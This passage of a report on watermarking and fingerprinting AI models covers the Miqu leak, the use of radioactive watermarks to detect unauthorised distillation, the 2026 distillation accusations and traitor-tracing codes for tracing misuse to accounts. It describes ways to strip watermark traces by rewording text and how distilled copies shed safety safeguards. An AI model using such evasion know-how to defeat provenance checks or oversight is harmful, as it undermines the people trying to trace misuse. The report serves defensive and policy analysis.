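These were small classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. But the reason for the conflict with private training applies to any mark that depends on memorising rare examples, including those in large language models. Marks embedded directly in the weights, and fingerprints that add nothing to the model, avoid the backdoor problem because neither needs a hidden response.

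### The Miqu leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes how people began to suspect the French company Mistral. The model expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models, and its test scores approached those of GPT-4, then the leading model. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on a cheaper computer.)

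Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained the old model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

The public evidence shows that Mistral put a watermark in the model and knew where the leak came from, but not that the watermark identified the leaker. It may have, since Uchida and colleagues had proposed giving each customer's copy its own mark seven years earlier. But Mensch did not explain what the watermark contained or how Mistral traced the leak. With only a few customers, the company might have identified the source by checking which of them had received that version.

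The public had linked Miqu to Mistral without a watermark. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from Llama 2-70B, as Mensch had said. Their test needed only the leaked file and a public model. It could not have identified which customer's copy leaked, because copies of one model sent to different customers have the same ancestry.

Identifying the model did not stop it from spreading. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Mensch suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand a takedown.

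A model's ancestry can also matter when nobody has stolen anything. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a team released Llama3-V without crediting the model it was derived from, another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team withdrew Llama3-V after public criticism. For the original developers this was a question of credit, but the same information would help a safety researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an open model and wants to know which other models inherited it. Zhu and colleagues mention both independent auditing and protecting intellectual property as purposes of their tests. Ownership technology fits safety best when it traces the ancestry of open models, because the evidence is strong, the weights are already public, and the test doesn't change the model.

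### Training output marks into open weights

Identifying an open model doesn't label its output. If separate code adds a watermark, anyone who runs the model can delete that code. Some researchers therefore train the marking into the weights, so that the model's output tends to contain patterns that a detector can recognise. Fernandez, for example, adapted image generators so that every image they produce carries a mark. Users can't switch off such a mark, but they can still change the weights.

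People routinely fine-tune open models for new tasks, quantize them and *merge* them, which usually means averaging the weights of several related models. Xu and colleagues list fine-tuning and merging among the changes that a good fingerprint should survive. A mark made with Uchida and colleagues' method might survive merging. If someone averages a marked network with an unmarked relative, the sum that determines each bit becomes the average of the two networks' sums, so the bit stays correct as long as the marked network's sum was larger in magnitude. There is no similarly simple guarantee that a memorised answer to a trigger will survive.

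*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, from 2026, reports that memorised answers used as fingerprints often don't survive fine-tuning or quantization. Whoever runs the model can also spot the odd answers and filter them out. The paper instead proposes training the model to watermark all its answers in one broad category, such as everything it writes in French. The owner can then ask the suspect model ordinary questions in French and combine the faint evidence from many replies.

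Pooling outputs makes such a mark more durable. In the earlier green-list example, a model that chose green words 70% of the time needed about 100 tokens for an expected *z* score of 4, if every word offered a real choice. If fine-tuning weakens the preference to 60%, the owner needs 400 tokens, and at 52% about 10,000. An owner with unrestricted access to query the model can collect 10,000 tokens in an afternoon, but a reader checking a single post has too little text. The mark may therefore still identify the model long after it has become too weak to label individual texts.

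How long the preference lasts should depend on what people train the model on next. Further training on unmarked French text would push the word choices back towards normal, while training on English computer code would change the model's French less. An owner can therefore help the mark last by putting it in a subject that few users will retrain the model on, but this doesn't help a company that has to label all of its model's output, because it needs the mark to survive in every language and subject.

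*Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) presents BiCoT, a method that places a watermark in the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. The researchers found that a few tokens in this reasoning, mostly digits in school-level mathematics problems, have an unusually large influence on the result. BiCoT trains the model so that its internal state lines up with a secret pattern at those tokens and stays clear of it at most others. Trying to remove the pattern therefore risks damaging the model's reasoning.

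The owner checks for the pattern by sending ordinary problems and reading the probabilities the service reports for the most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning shifts these probabilities, so BiCoT estimates the shift from a set of reference tokens and subtracts it before testing. Lu and colleagues report reliable detection after fine-tuning, quantization and attempts to disguise the output, with little loss of reasoning ability.

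A thief can avoid the test by offering the model through a service that returns only text, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover this case. Like the French watermark, BiCoT helps an owner who can query a suspect model extensively. A reader who has only one English paragraph from either model would have nothing to check.

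## Detecting models trained on another model's outputs

A rival can copy much of what one model (the teacher) does without using its weights, by training another model (the student) on its answers. This is *distillation*, the kind of imitation that CATER was meant to reveal. Zhu and colleagues' weight comparison can't link the student to the teacher, because the student has its own weights.

Much distillation is ordinary engineering. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, describes how Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions and OpenAI and others offer customers distillation tools. Disputes arise when the original model's developer has not agreed to the distillation. Fernandez notes that people may regard such training as theft, and Anthropic complains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors gain powerful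 abilities at a fraction of the usual time and cost.

Anthropic also considers such distillation a safety problem. The company builds systems to stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks, and thinks a distilled copy is unlikely to retain them. If the copy's developer publishes the weights, anyone can run it. The argument is plausible because some safeguards are separate filters that screen requests, and a student model can't learn those from Claude's answers. It might learn to refuse from Claude's refusals, but its developer can leave those out of the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds, without giving figures, that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

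### The trace a watermark leaves in a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a text watermark can reveal distillation. "Radioactive" is an older term for training data that leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it.

Suppose the green-list method makes "turned" green and "became" red after "the weather". The teacher then produces "the weather turned" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its text learns to do the same. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so the student learns many small, unrelated biases. The ordinary detector finds little in the student's text, because most words in that text follow word pairs that were rare or absent in the marked training text.

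Sander and colleagues therefore tested for the habits where they should appear. If the teacher's owner has the student's weights, the owner feeds marked text through the student and records the student's most likely next token at each position. If the owner can only query the student, it uses the kind of prompts the teacher answered and scores only tokens that follow combinations common in the teacher's marked text.

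For the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text carried the mark. The table gives p-values, the probability that a student trained on no marked text would score at least as high by chance.

| What the teacher's owner knows | With the student's weights | With only the student's answers |
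|---|---|---|
| Which answers the student's developer collected | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked text | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked text |
| Nothing about the student's training data | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked text | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked text |

Such small p-values are possible because the owner can score so much text. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so an innocent student should choose green tokens 25% of the time. Over the 225,000 tokens scored in the tests with weights, the standard deviation of that share is

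√(0.25 × 0.75 / 225,000) ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09 percentage points. A student that chose green tokens 25.4% of the time would already give a p-value below 10⁻⁵. In a single passage of 200 tokens nobody could notice such a preference.

As in ordinary detection, the owner must count repeated combinations only once, and must also leave out any that appear in the prompt, since a student can copy a marked phrase it has just read. When Sander and colleagues omitted these precautions in the tests that used only answers, students that had never trained on marked text received an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which an owner could mistake for overwhelming proof against an innocent rival. With the precautions, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

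The trace also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. In tests where all the student's training text was watermarked and the owner scored 30,000 tokens of its answers, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer combinations recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn them. Aaronson's scheme showed the same decline. SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, uses four in its published form, so the longer window that hinders forgers probably also makes distillation harder to detect. Scoring more text would help, though the trace may be very faint if only a small part of the student's training data came from the teacher.

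### Attempts to remove the trace, and marks built for the purpose

A developer who suspects a trace can try to remove it by training the student further on human writing. Sander and colleagues tried this on a student whose training text was 10% marked. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence that the student was trained on marked text.

Rewording the answers before training should work better, because the student model then never sees most of the marked combinations of tokens. If rewording replaces half the tokens at scattered positions, only one in eight three-token combinations survives, and one in 32 five-token combinations. Training data that was 10% marked might then leave about as much trace as data that was 1% marked, which is too little for the test to detect reliably without records of what the developer collected. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent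 Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) explains that more targeted methods, which work out the watermark's pattern before removing it, require knowing the type of watermark and how many preceding tokens it uses. Published designs reveal the type and often suggest the number.

A developer who rewords the text must process a huge amount of it without introducing errors, and can't see which words carry the mark. A public detector would make it easier to remove the mark this way, as it does for other removal methods. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service for Claude's text. The service would help people identify AI text, but it could also help a distiller hide where training data came from.

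Some newer watermarks are meant to reveal distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) presents one that is also meant to establish provenance. The student in its evaluation, a version of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B model, was trained on worked solutions to problems it could not already solve. All three watermarks tested transferred to the student, with results far beyond the 1% significance threshold. This is encouraging because many distillers want worked reasoning. But the test used the exact training text and the student's weights, which is the easiest of the four cases in the table above.

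A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words, so it can't reveal a student model that learned from a teacher model's scores. In this kind of training, the student writes its own answers, the teacher grades them, and the student learns to write answers that earn higher grades. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the scores instead, so that the student learns a recognisable answer format and way of solving problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. This addresses a real gap, since Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide training rewards.

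### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them.

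| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected written-out reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did much the same |
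| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax resold access to US models through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations.

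In April, the White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies named six companies in a joint warning (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first observed in July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

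The accused companies have said little about the account records. Moonshot's most detailed public reply came in July and concerned its new model, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, who denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited original changes to its architecture. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese embassy in Washington also denied the US claims, according to TechRadar.

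Outside observers disagreed about K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). The Decoder thought K3's weakness in mathematics and cybersecurity might suggest distillation. Because Moonshot published K3's weights, a test like Sander and colleagues' could have replaced some of this guesswork, but only if the teacher model's text had been watermarked.

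### What the evidence came from

As evidence for these campaigns, Anthropic lists internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners, but no watermark. For example, metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its product plans. Some evidence came from the requests themselves, since SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software. Claude's text watermark could not have helped, because Anthropic announced it in mid-August for future models, and the campaigns in the table had ended by July.

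Account records can show that someone collected a model's answers, and often who it was. They are weaker evidence that the answers were used for training. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but an outsider can't verify this from a count of exchanges. A watermark trace in the Qwen models would be more direct evidence. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that purchased conversations are harder to stop than direct attacks. The buyer has no account for Anthropic to ban, but the resold text would still carry the watermark.

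However, the trace can't show how the developer obtained the text. Sander and colleagues mention that freelancers hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT. Marked answers also end up on public websites, and developers who collect text from the web will train on them unknowingly. As more companies mark everything their models write, weak traces may become common in models whose developers never meant to copy another model. A trace would be better evidence of a covert campaign if the provider had used a separate key to mark its answers to suspicious accounts, or could match the trace to account records.

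### Whether ownership and safety coincide

Anthropic argues that the same copying costs it business and spreads abilities without safeguards, so a tool that exposes the copying should serve both commercial and safety interests. Detection does serve both while a copying campaign is under way, because blocking the campaign protects the company's investment and limits what the student model can learn. It does less for safety once the student is trained, because finding a trace in the model doesn't add safeguards to it and, as with Miqu, doesn't stop published weights from spreading. Moonshot released K3's weights despite the accusations.

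Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that safeguards work better than detection. The company says Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, both of which Zhipu judged less protected. Anthropic has an interest in presenting Fable this way, but the mechanism makes sense, since a student model can't learn from answers the teacher model doesn't give. The safeguards would also have been useful for safety even if no one had tried to copy the model.

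Detection could still deter later campaigns if it led to penalties, or help authorities choose which models to examine. But an examiner can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing how its developer trained it. According to The Decoder, a British test found K3's cyber skills far behind those of leading models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking. This difference in ability matters more for safety than whether either model learned from Claude. A customer with permission to distil a model might also produce a copy without safeguards, and a search for unauthorised copying would miss it.

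The same test would also detect harmless distillation. Sander and colleagues list many research models trained on answers from commercial chatbots. The test is most powerful when the owner has the student's weights and knows its training data, and academic and open-source developers often publish both. It is weakest against a company that conceals its access through resellers and keeps its model private. Enforcement based on radioactivity alone would therefore catch small, open projects more easily than the covert campaigns used to justify it.

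Anthropic's definition of "illicit distillation" would exclude most academic work, because it covers only covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale. OpenAI defines "adversarial distillation" as systematic and unauthorised use, whether covert or not. Neither definition depends on whether the student is dangerous, and the provider decides what it authorises. The provider also holds the watermark key, runs the test and may gain from the result. Governments are not neutral either. Just Security published a proposal for escalating US legal measures against Chinese distillation, while China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

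An outside examiner could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring a key timestamped before the alleged copying and by also running the test on unrelated models, such as those trained before the watermark existed. The same precautions guard against false ownership claims. Without the timestamp, a provider could try 100,000 keys on a model that was never trained on its outputs and expect about one to give a p-value of 10⁻⁵ or lower by chance.

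## Tracing misuse to an account

A watermark shared by all of a provider's customers can show that someone trained a model on the provider's answers, but not which customer collected them. The same limit applies to a fraudulent letter or a fake photograph. To trace any of these to an account, the provider needs a recipient-specific mark or records of who received what. Researchers first developed recipient-specific marks for sellers of television and film, who wanted to know which customer had leaked their property.

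### Finding the customer behind a pirate decoder

A pay-television company broadcasts one encrypted signal, and each customer's decoder contains keys that unlock it. A customer can copy those keys into other decoders and sell those decoders. *Traitor tracing* means examining a pirate decoder to work out whose keys it contains.

Blayer and Tassa describe an early method in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*. The company makes several versions of each key and gives every customer a different selection. Customers may mix their keys to hide where the pirate decoder came from, so the company must decide how many colluders to withstand. To withstand ten, it makes 40 versions of each key. At least one of the ten must have supplied a tenth or more of the decoder's keys, while an innocent customer matches only about one key in 40 by chance. The company accuses whoever matches best,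 and if the decoder contains enough keys, that person is almost certainly guilty.

A film distributor can cut a film into short segments, make nearly identical versions of each, and give every customer a different sequence of versions. Making forty versions of every segment would be a lot of work, so later researchers used two, and each segment carries one bit.

*Collusion* is the combining of several copies to damage or disguise their marks. It is a serious threat to films because the copies are identical except for the marks. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) explains that customers who compare their copies can see where the marks are and alter them.

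Even simple averaging helps colluders avoid being traced. If ten customers average their copies of a picture marked with Cox and colleagues' method, the picture stays the same but each mark shrinks to a tenth of its strength. If they then add noise as strong as one full mark, every colluder's detector score falls to about 3, below the threshold of 5. The same noise on a single copy would only lower the score from 32 to 22.

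### Codes that withstand collusion

Boneh and Shaw's solution was to choose the customers' bit sequences so that colluders can't avoid incriminating themselves. A small version of their basic code for three customers looks like this:

| Customer | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 2 | 0000 | 1111 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0000 |

Before marking the film, the distributor shuffles the eight positions into a secret order that is the same for every customer. Suppose customers 1 and 3 collude. Their copies differ at every position, so they can choose either bit at each one. But any 1 in the first block incriminates customer 1, the only person with 1s there, and any 0 in the second block incriminates customer 3, the only person with 0s there. To frame customer 2, they would have to put 0s in exactly the four positions of the first block. They don't know which four those are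 because the order is secret, and a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right. Longer blocks make success much less likely.

The drawback is that the length of this basic code grows with the cube of the number of customers. Boneh and Shaw also built a version for large audiences, whose length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Gábor Tardos later reduced that growth to the square of the number of colluders.

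In Tardos's code, the distributor picks a probability *p* for each position, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 there with that probability. When a pirate copy turns up, the distributor scores every customer at the positions where the copy has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.1, for example, a match gains three points and a mismatch loses a third of a point. An innocent customer matches a tenth of the time, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The colluders supplied the 1s in the pirate copy, so their scores tend to rise, and the distributor accuses everyone above a threshold.

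The original length of the code is

*m* = 100*c*²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where *c* is the number of colluders and ε limits the chance of accusing a particular innocent customer. The brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 10⁻⁶ the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. Two colluders then require 100 × 4 × 14 = 5,600 bits, and ten require 100 × 100 × 14 = 140,000.

Because ε is the chance of accusing one particular innocent customer, a distributor with a million customers needs ε = 10⁻¹² to keep the chance of accusing any innocent customer to one in a million. That doubles both lengths. But Blayer and Tassa proved that a code about a quarter as long as the original is enough, and in their simulations it could be at least 16 times shorter, which would cut the first two figures to about 350 and 8,750 bits.

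A two-hour film that carries one bit a second can hold 7,200 bits, enough for Tardos's original code against two colluders and nearly enough for the shortened code against ten. SynthID-O, Google's image watermark, carries 136 bits, too few even for the shortened code against two. A page of about 700 tokens can carry roughly 110 bits at the rate of a recent method discussed below. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) also derive an upper limit. They show that a mark that leaves a model's probabilities intact can't carry more bits than the text's entropy, or unpredictability. They measured about 3.4 bits per token for a small version of Qwen2.5, so a page of its text could hold at most about 2,400 bits.

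Collusion is a smaller threat to AI output than to films, because two customers who ask for the same essay get different essays, and comparing them reveals little about the identifying marks. But one person can easily open ten accounts, request an essay from each, and mix the passages. Image editing may be more vulnerable, because someone could upload the same photograph through ten accounts, ask for the same tiny change, and average the results to weaken the marks.

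Blayer and Tassa also argue that accusing an innocent customer is much worse than missing a pirate. They would accept a code that fails to identify pirates three times in four, since pirates tend to leak repeatedly and would on average be caught by the fourth leak. This reasoning also applies to spammers and professional fraudsters, but not to someone who releases a single fake recording the night before an election.

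### One suspect or a billion accounts

An AI company that finds a harmful video usually has no suspect, and chance matches multiply with the number of accounts it tests. At an error rate of one in a million, a match is strong evidence against an account that a tip-off has already singled out. But a search of a billion accounts should produce

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

innocent matches. Even if the test also finds the guilty account, investigators have about a thousand others to rule out.

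The company can use a stricter threshold. With an error rate of 10⁻¹² per account, a search of a billion accounts would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching an innocent one. In the green-list example, where a marked model chooses green words 70% of the time, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ requires a score of about 4.8 and 140 tokens of text, while an error rate of 10⁻¹² requires a score of about 7 and 310 tokens. Testing a billion accounts instead of one therefore takes only a little more than twice as much text.

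Confirming that the error rate really is 10⁻¹² is harder. If the standard deviation is 1.26, as European Commission researchers measured for one variant of the green-list method, the same threshold would match about 12 innocent accounts in a search of a billion. A provider could check the rate by testing human-written texts against millions of keys it has never assigned. Phan and colleagues similarly recommend that providers report error rates for the number of keys they actually use.

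In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) tested a version of Aaronson's method that gives each user a separate key and counts a text as marked if any key scores above a threshold. The detector wrongly flagged 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 keys and 29.5% with 2,000 keys. They chose thresholds by searching for good settings on sample texts, not by fixing a strict limit on false positives. A careful provider that set such a limit would see much lower rates but would miss more marked texts.

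The proposed remedy is to divide the tokens between two marks. One mark is the same for everybody and shows whether the text came from the model, while the other identifies the user. With 2,000 keys, requiring both tests to pass reduced false positives to 9.5%. Because fewer tokens carry the user's mark, the share of texts for which the system gave the fully correct answer fell from 72% to 69%. This seems a good trade when a wrong answer can lead to someone losing an account.

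### How much text an account mark needs

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. The victims won't check its messages for watermarks, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. But once the scam is discovered, investigators may have the messages. If the watermark identified the scammer's account, the AI provider could close it.

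If each user has a separate key, the detector has to try every user's key. Cohen and colleagues instead give each user a binary number and use two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. A billion users need 30 digits, so only 60 keys. As the model writes, the software picks a random digit of the user's number for each passage and marks the passage with the key for that digit's value. The detector tries all 60 keys to recover the number.

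A single surviving passage is enough to show that the text came from the model, but reading the whole number requires at least one passage for every digit. Some digits will come up several times before others appear at all. For *L* digits and a failure probability of *e*^(−λ), Cohen and colleagues' bound on the number of passages is

*L*(ln *L* + λ)

For 30 digits and a 0.1% chance of failure, this gives 30 × (3.4 + 6.9), or about 310 passages. If each passage needed 100 tokens, the text would need 31,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 words. Months of scam messages might contain that many words, but a single threatening letter wouldn't.

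Cohen and colleagues handle collusion by choosing the users' numbers from a code related to Tardos's. If several users mix their texts, tracing identifies at least one of them and almost never an innocent person. The text required grows roughly with the square of the number of colluders, and the tracing software has to check every user. The proof also assumes a watermark that nobody can detect without the key, which the green-list method and Aaronson's scheme don't provide. Without such a watermark, the guarantee holds only if the suspicious text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders.

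Newer methods need much less text but lack this kind of guarantee. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads several bits of the message over each token and adds an error-correcting code. It recovered 32-bit messages from 200 tokens 89.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the earlier BiMark. With 16-bit messages and one token in ten replaced, it succeeded 86% of the time. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90% extraction accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. If that figure counts individual bits, only about 3% of messages would be recovered without error, since 0.9³² is about 0.03. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) still describes short texts as hard to attribute. Its method gives each message a longer codeword so that the detector can look up the message in a codebook.

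A 32-bit number can distinguish 4.3 billion accounts, but a provider with a billion customers would use nearly a quarter of them. If the detector misreads one message in ten and the errors are random, about one traced text in 40 will point to an innocent customer. With 50-bit numbers, a random misreading would match a customer only about one time in a million, but the mark would need more text.

In theory, very little text is needed to trace misuse to an account. Li and colleagues analyse a mark in which an account's key fully determines what the model writes. The probability that another account's key would produce the same text equals the probability that an unmarked model would write it. A provider with *N* accounts should therefore name an account only if that probability is below δ/*N*, where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong accusation. For a billion accounts and δ = 0.001, the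 limit is 10⁻¹². Each token of Qwen2.5's text typically makes the exact wording about ten times less likely, so 12 tokens are enough. But changing a single word breaks this method, and Li and colleagues leave open how much text an equally unobtrusive mark would need if it had to survive editing.

They also tested the green-list method on GPT-2, an old model, with a separate key for each user. Detecting a mark took about 28 tokens regardless of the number of users. Picking the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 with 270 million. Many texts may therefore be long enough to identify as a model's output but too short to trace to the user who requested them. A provider would need far better than even odds before accusing anyone. Newer models also choose words less randomly than GPT-2.

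### What has identified accounts in practice

AI companies already trace misuse, mostly without provenance technology. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review what the account did, try to identify who is behind it, and ban it.

An account's requests often reveal a great deal. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people running the accounts asked ChatGPT to write code to log in automatically to several social media platforms, and to edit work reports that discussed how the operation avoided exposure. Investigators could not have learned as much from a mark on the finished posts.

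Public posts can help establish who is behind an account, but they can also be inconclusive. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the accounts' users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. In another case, OpenAI found that an X account had posted both a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of President Trump and images that an earlier Chinese influence operation had shared. The company said this was not enough to prove a connection.

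One case closely resembles Cohen and colleagues' example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network linked to Cambodia that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the accounts by February, months before it introduced its text watermark.

These reports can't show how often providers fail to find the account, and their cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic said it chose the most notable and novel activity for its September report, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Providers also learn most easily about misuse that their own systems can detect, so the reports may undercount cases in which the only evidence is a file circulating elsewhere.

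An account mark helps only if the output leaves the user's computer and somebody finds it.

| Misuse | What outsiders may find | What an account mark could add | What the provider's records could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake picture or video | The file | A link to the account, if the mark survives | The request and any uploaded photograph |
| Influence campaign | Many short posts | Little from one post, more from a group of posts | Plans, personas and work reports |
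| Romance scam | Months of messages, if a victim shares them | Possibly the account number | The instructions given to the chatbot |
| Malware | Usually a compiled program | Usually nothing | Requests for code and help with errors |
| Private technical advice | Nothing | Nothing | The conversation |

Malware leaves a public trace, but the mark is usually lost because a compiler translates the code into machine instructions and discards comments and most other choices of wording that could carry it. In cyber operations and biological misuse, both covered in Anthropic's September report, a user can also read an answer and act on it without publishing anything, which leaves investigators no text to examine. Account marks therefore work best for tracing deception and are almost useless for tracing the misuse of dangerous knowledge.

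### Marks compared with logs and stored output

A provider that stores its output can also search it for a suspicious text or picture, a method called *output retrieval*. The search can compare meanings as well as exact words, so it may find a text that someone has reworded thoroughly enough to erase a watermark. It also works on short answers and standard code, which have no room for a watermark. A match also leads to the request that produced the output. The method works less well on common material such as cover letters.

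Such searches depend on keeping everyone's conversations. An account mark requires only a table linking numbers to accounts, so it can work after the provider has deleted the conversation. Fu and Russell argue that marks, if providers disclose them properly, could replace more intrusive measures, because a provider could find and close spammers' accounts without monitoring every customer's requests. This is a good argument for spam, but it fails for private misuse, which only monitoring can reveal. A provider that has to monitor for bioweapons anyway would be using marks in addition to monitoring.

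Marks and logs can work well together. A 16-bit mark would divide a billion accounts into about 65,000 groups of roughly 15,000. The provider could then search the logged output of one group, without relying on the mark to identify a single customer.

The provider's records can also reveal that a mark was misread, because they would show that the named customer never received anything similar. They are less useful against forgery if the forger started from something the customer had generated and shared. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using a detected mark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

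Even a correct trace may lead to the wrong person. Film screeners have been leaked by people other than their intended recipients. AI accounts are easier to share, steal or open under a false name, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. Closing the account still stops its use, but identifying the person responsible requires payment details, internet addresses or other evidence.

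### The yellow dots on colour prints

Colour laser printers have used recipient-specific marks for decades. Many models cover each page with a repeating pattern of tiny yellow dots that are almost invisible on white paper. Manufacturers introduced them in the 1980s, when governments feared that colour copiers would make it easy to counterfeit banknotes. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one Xerox series and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

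The dots work for reasons that don't carry over well to AI text. A sheet of paper has plenty of blank space, so the printer can repeat the pattern many times, and even a torn piece may contain a full copy. Most people have never heard of the dots, and those who have can't easily print in colour without them. A serial number identifies only the machine, just as an account number identifies only the account, so investigators also need sales or maintenance records to work out who used the printer.

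Police forces rarely describe their methods, so it is hard to establish how much the dots have helped them. In 2004, reports emerged that the Dutch authorities had used the dots to pursue counterfeiters. In the best-known case, *The Intercept*, a US news site, published a scan of a secret National Security Agency report in 2017, and readers decoded the date and serial number from dots on the pages. The FBI had already arrested the source, a contractor named Reality Winner. Its affidavit relied on the agency's logs rather than the dots. The logs showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the news site from a work computer. The dots could have helped to identify the printer, but the logs were enough to lead investigators to Winner.

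The main objection to the dots is that manufacturers introduced them without telling customers. The dots mark a political leaflet just as they mark a counterfeit banknote, and customers can't turn them off. In 2008 the European Commission said that identifying people through such marks might violate their rights to privacy and data protection. In 2018 researchers in Dresden released software that hides the pattern by adding more dots. Counterfeiters can use it as easily as dissidents can, and people who don't know about the dots remain traceable.

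### When tracing becomes surveillance

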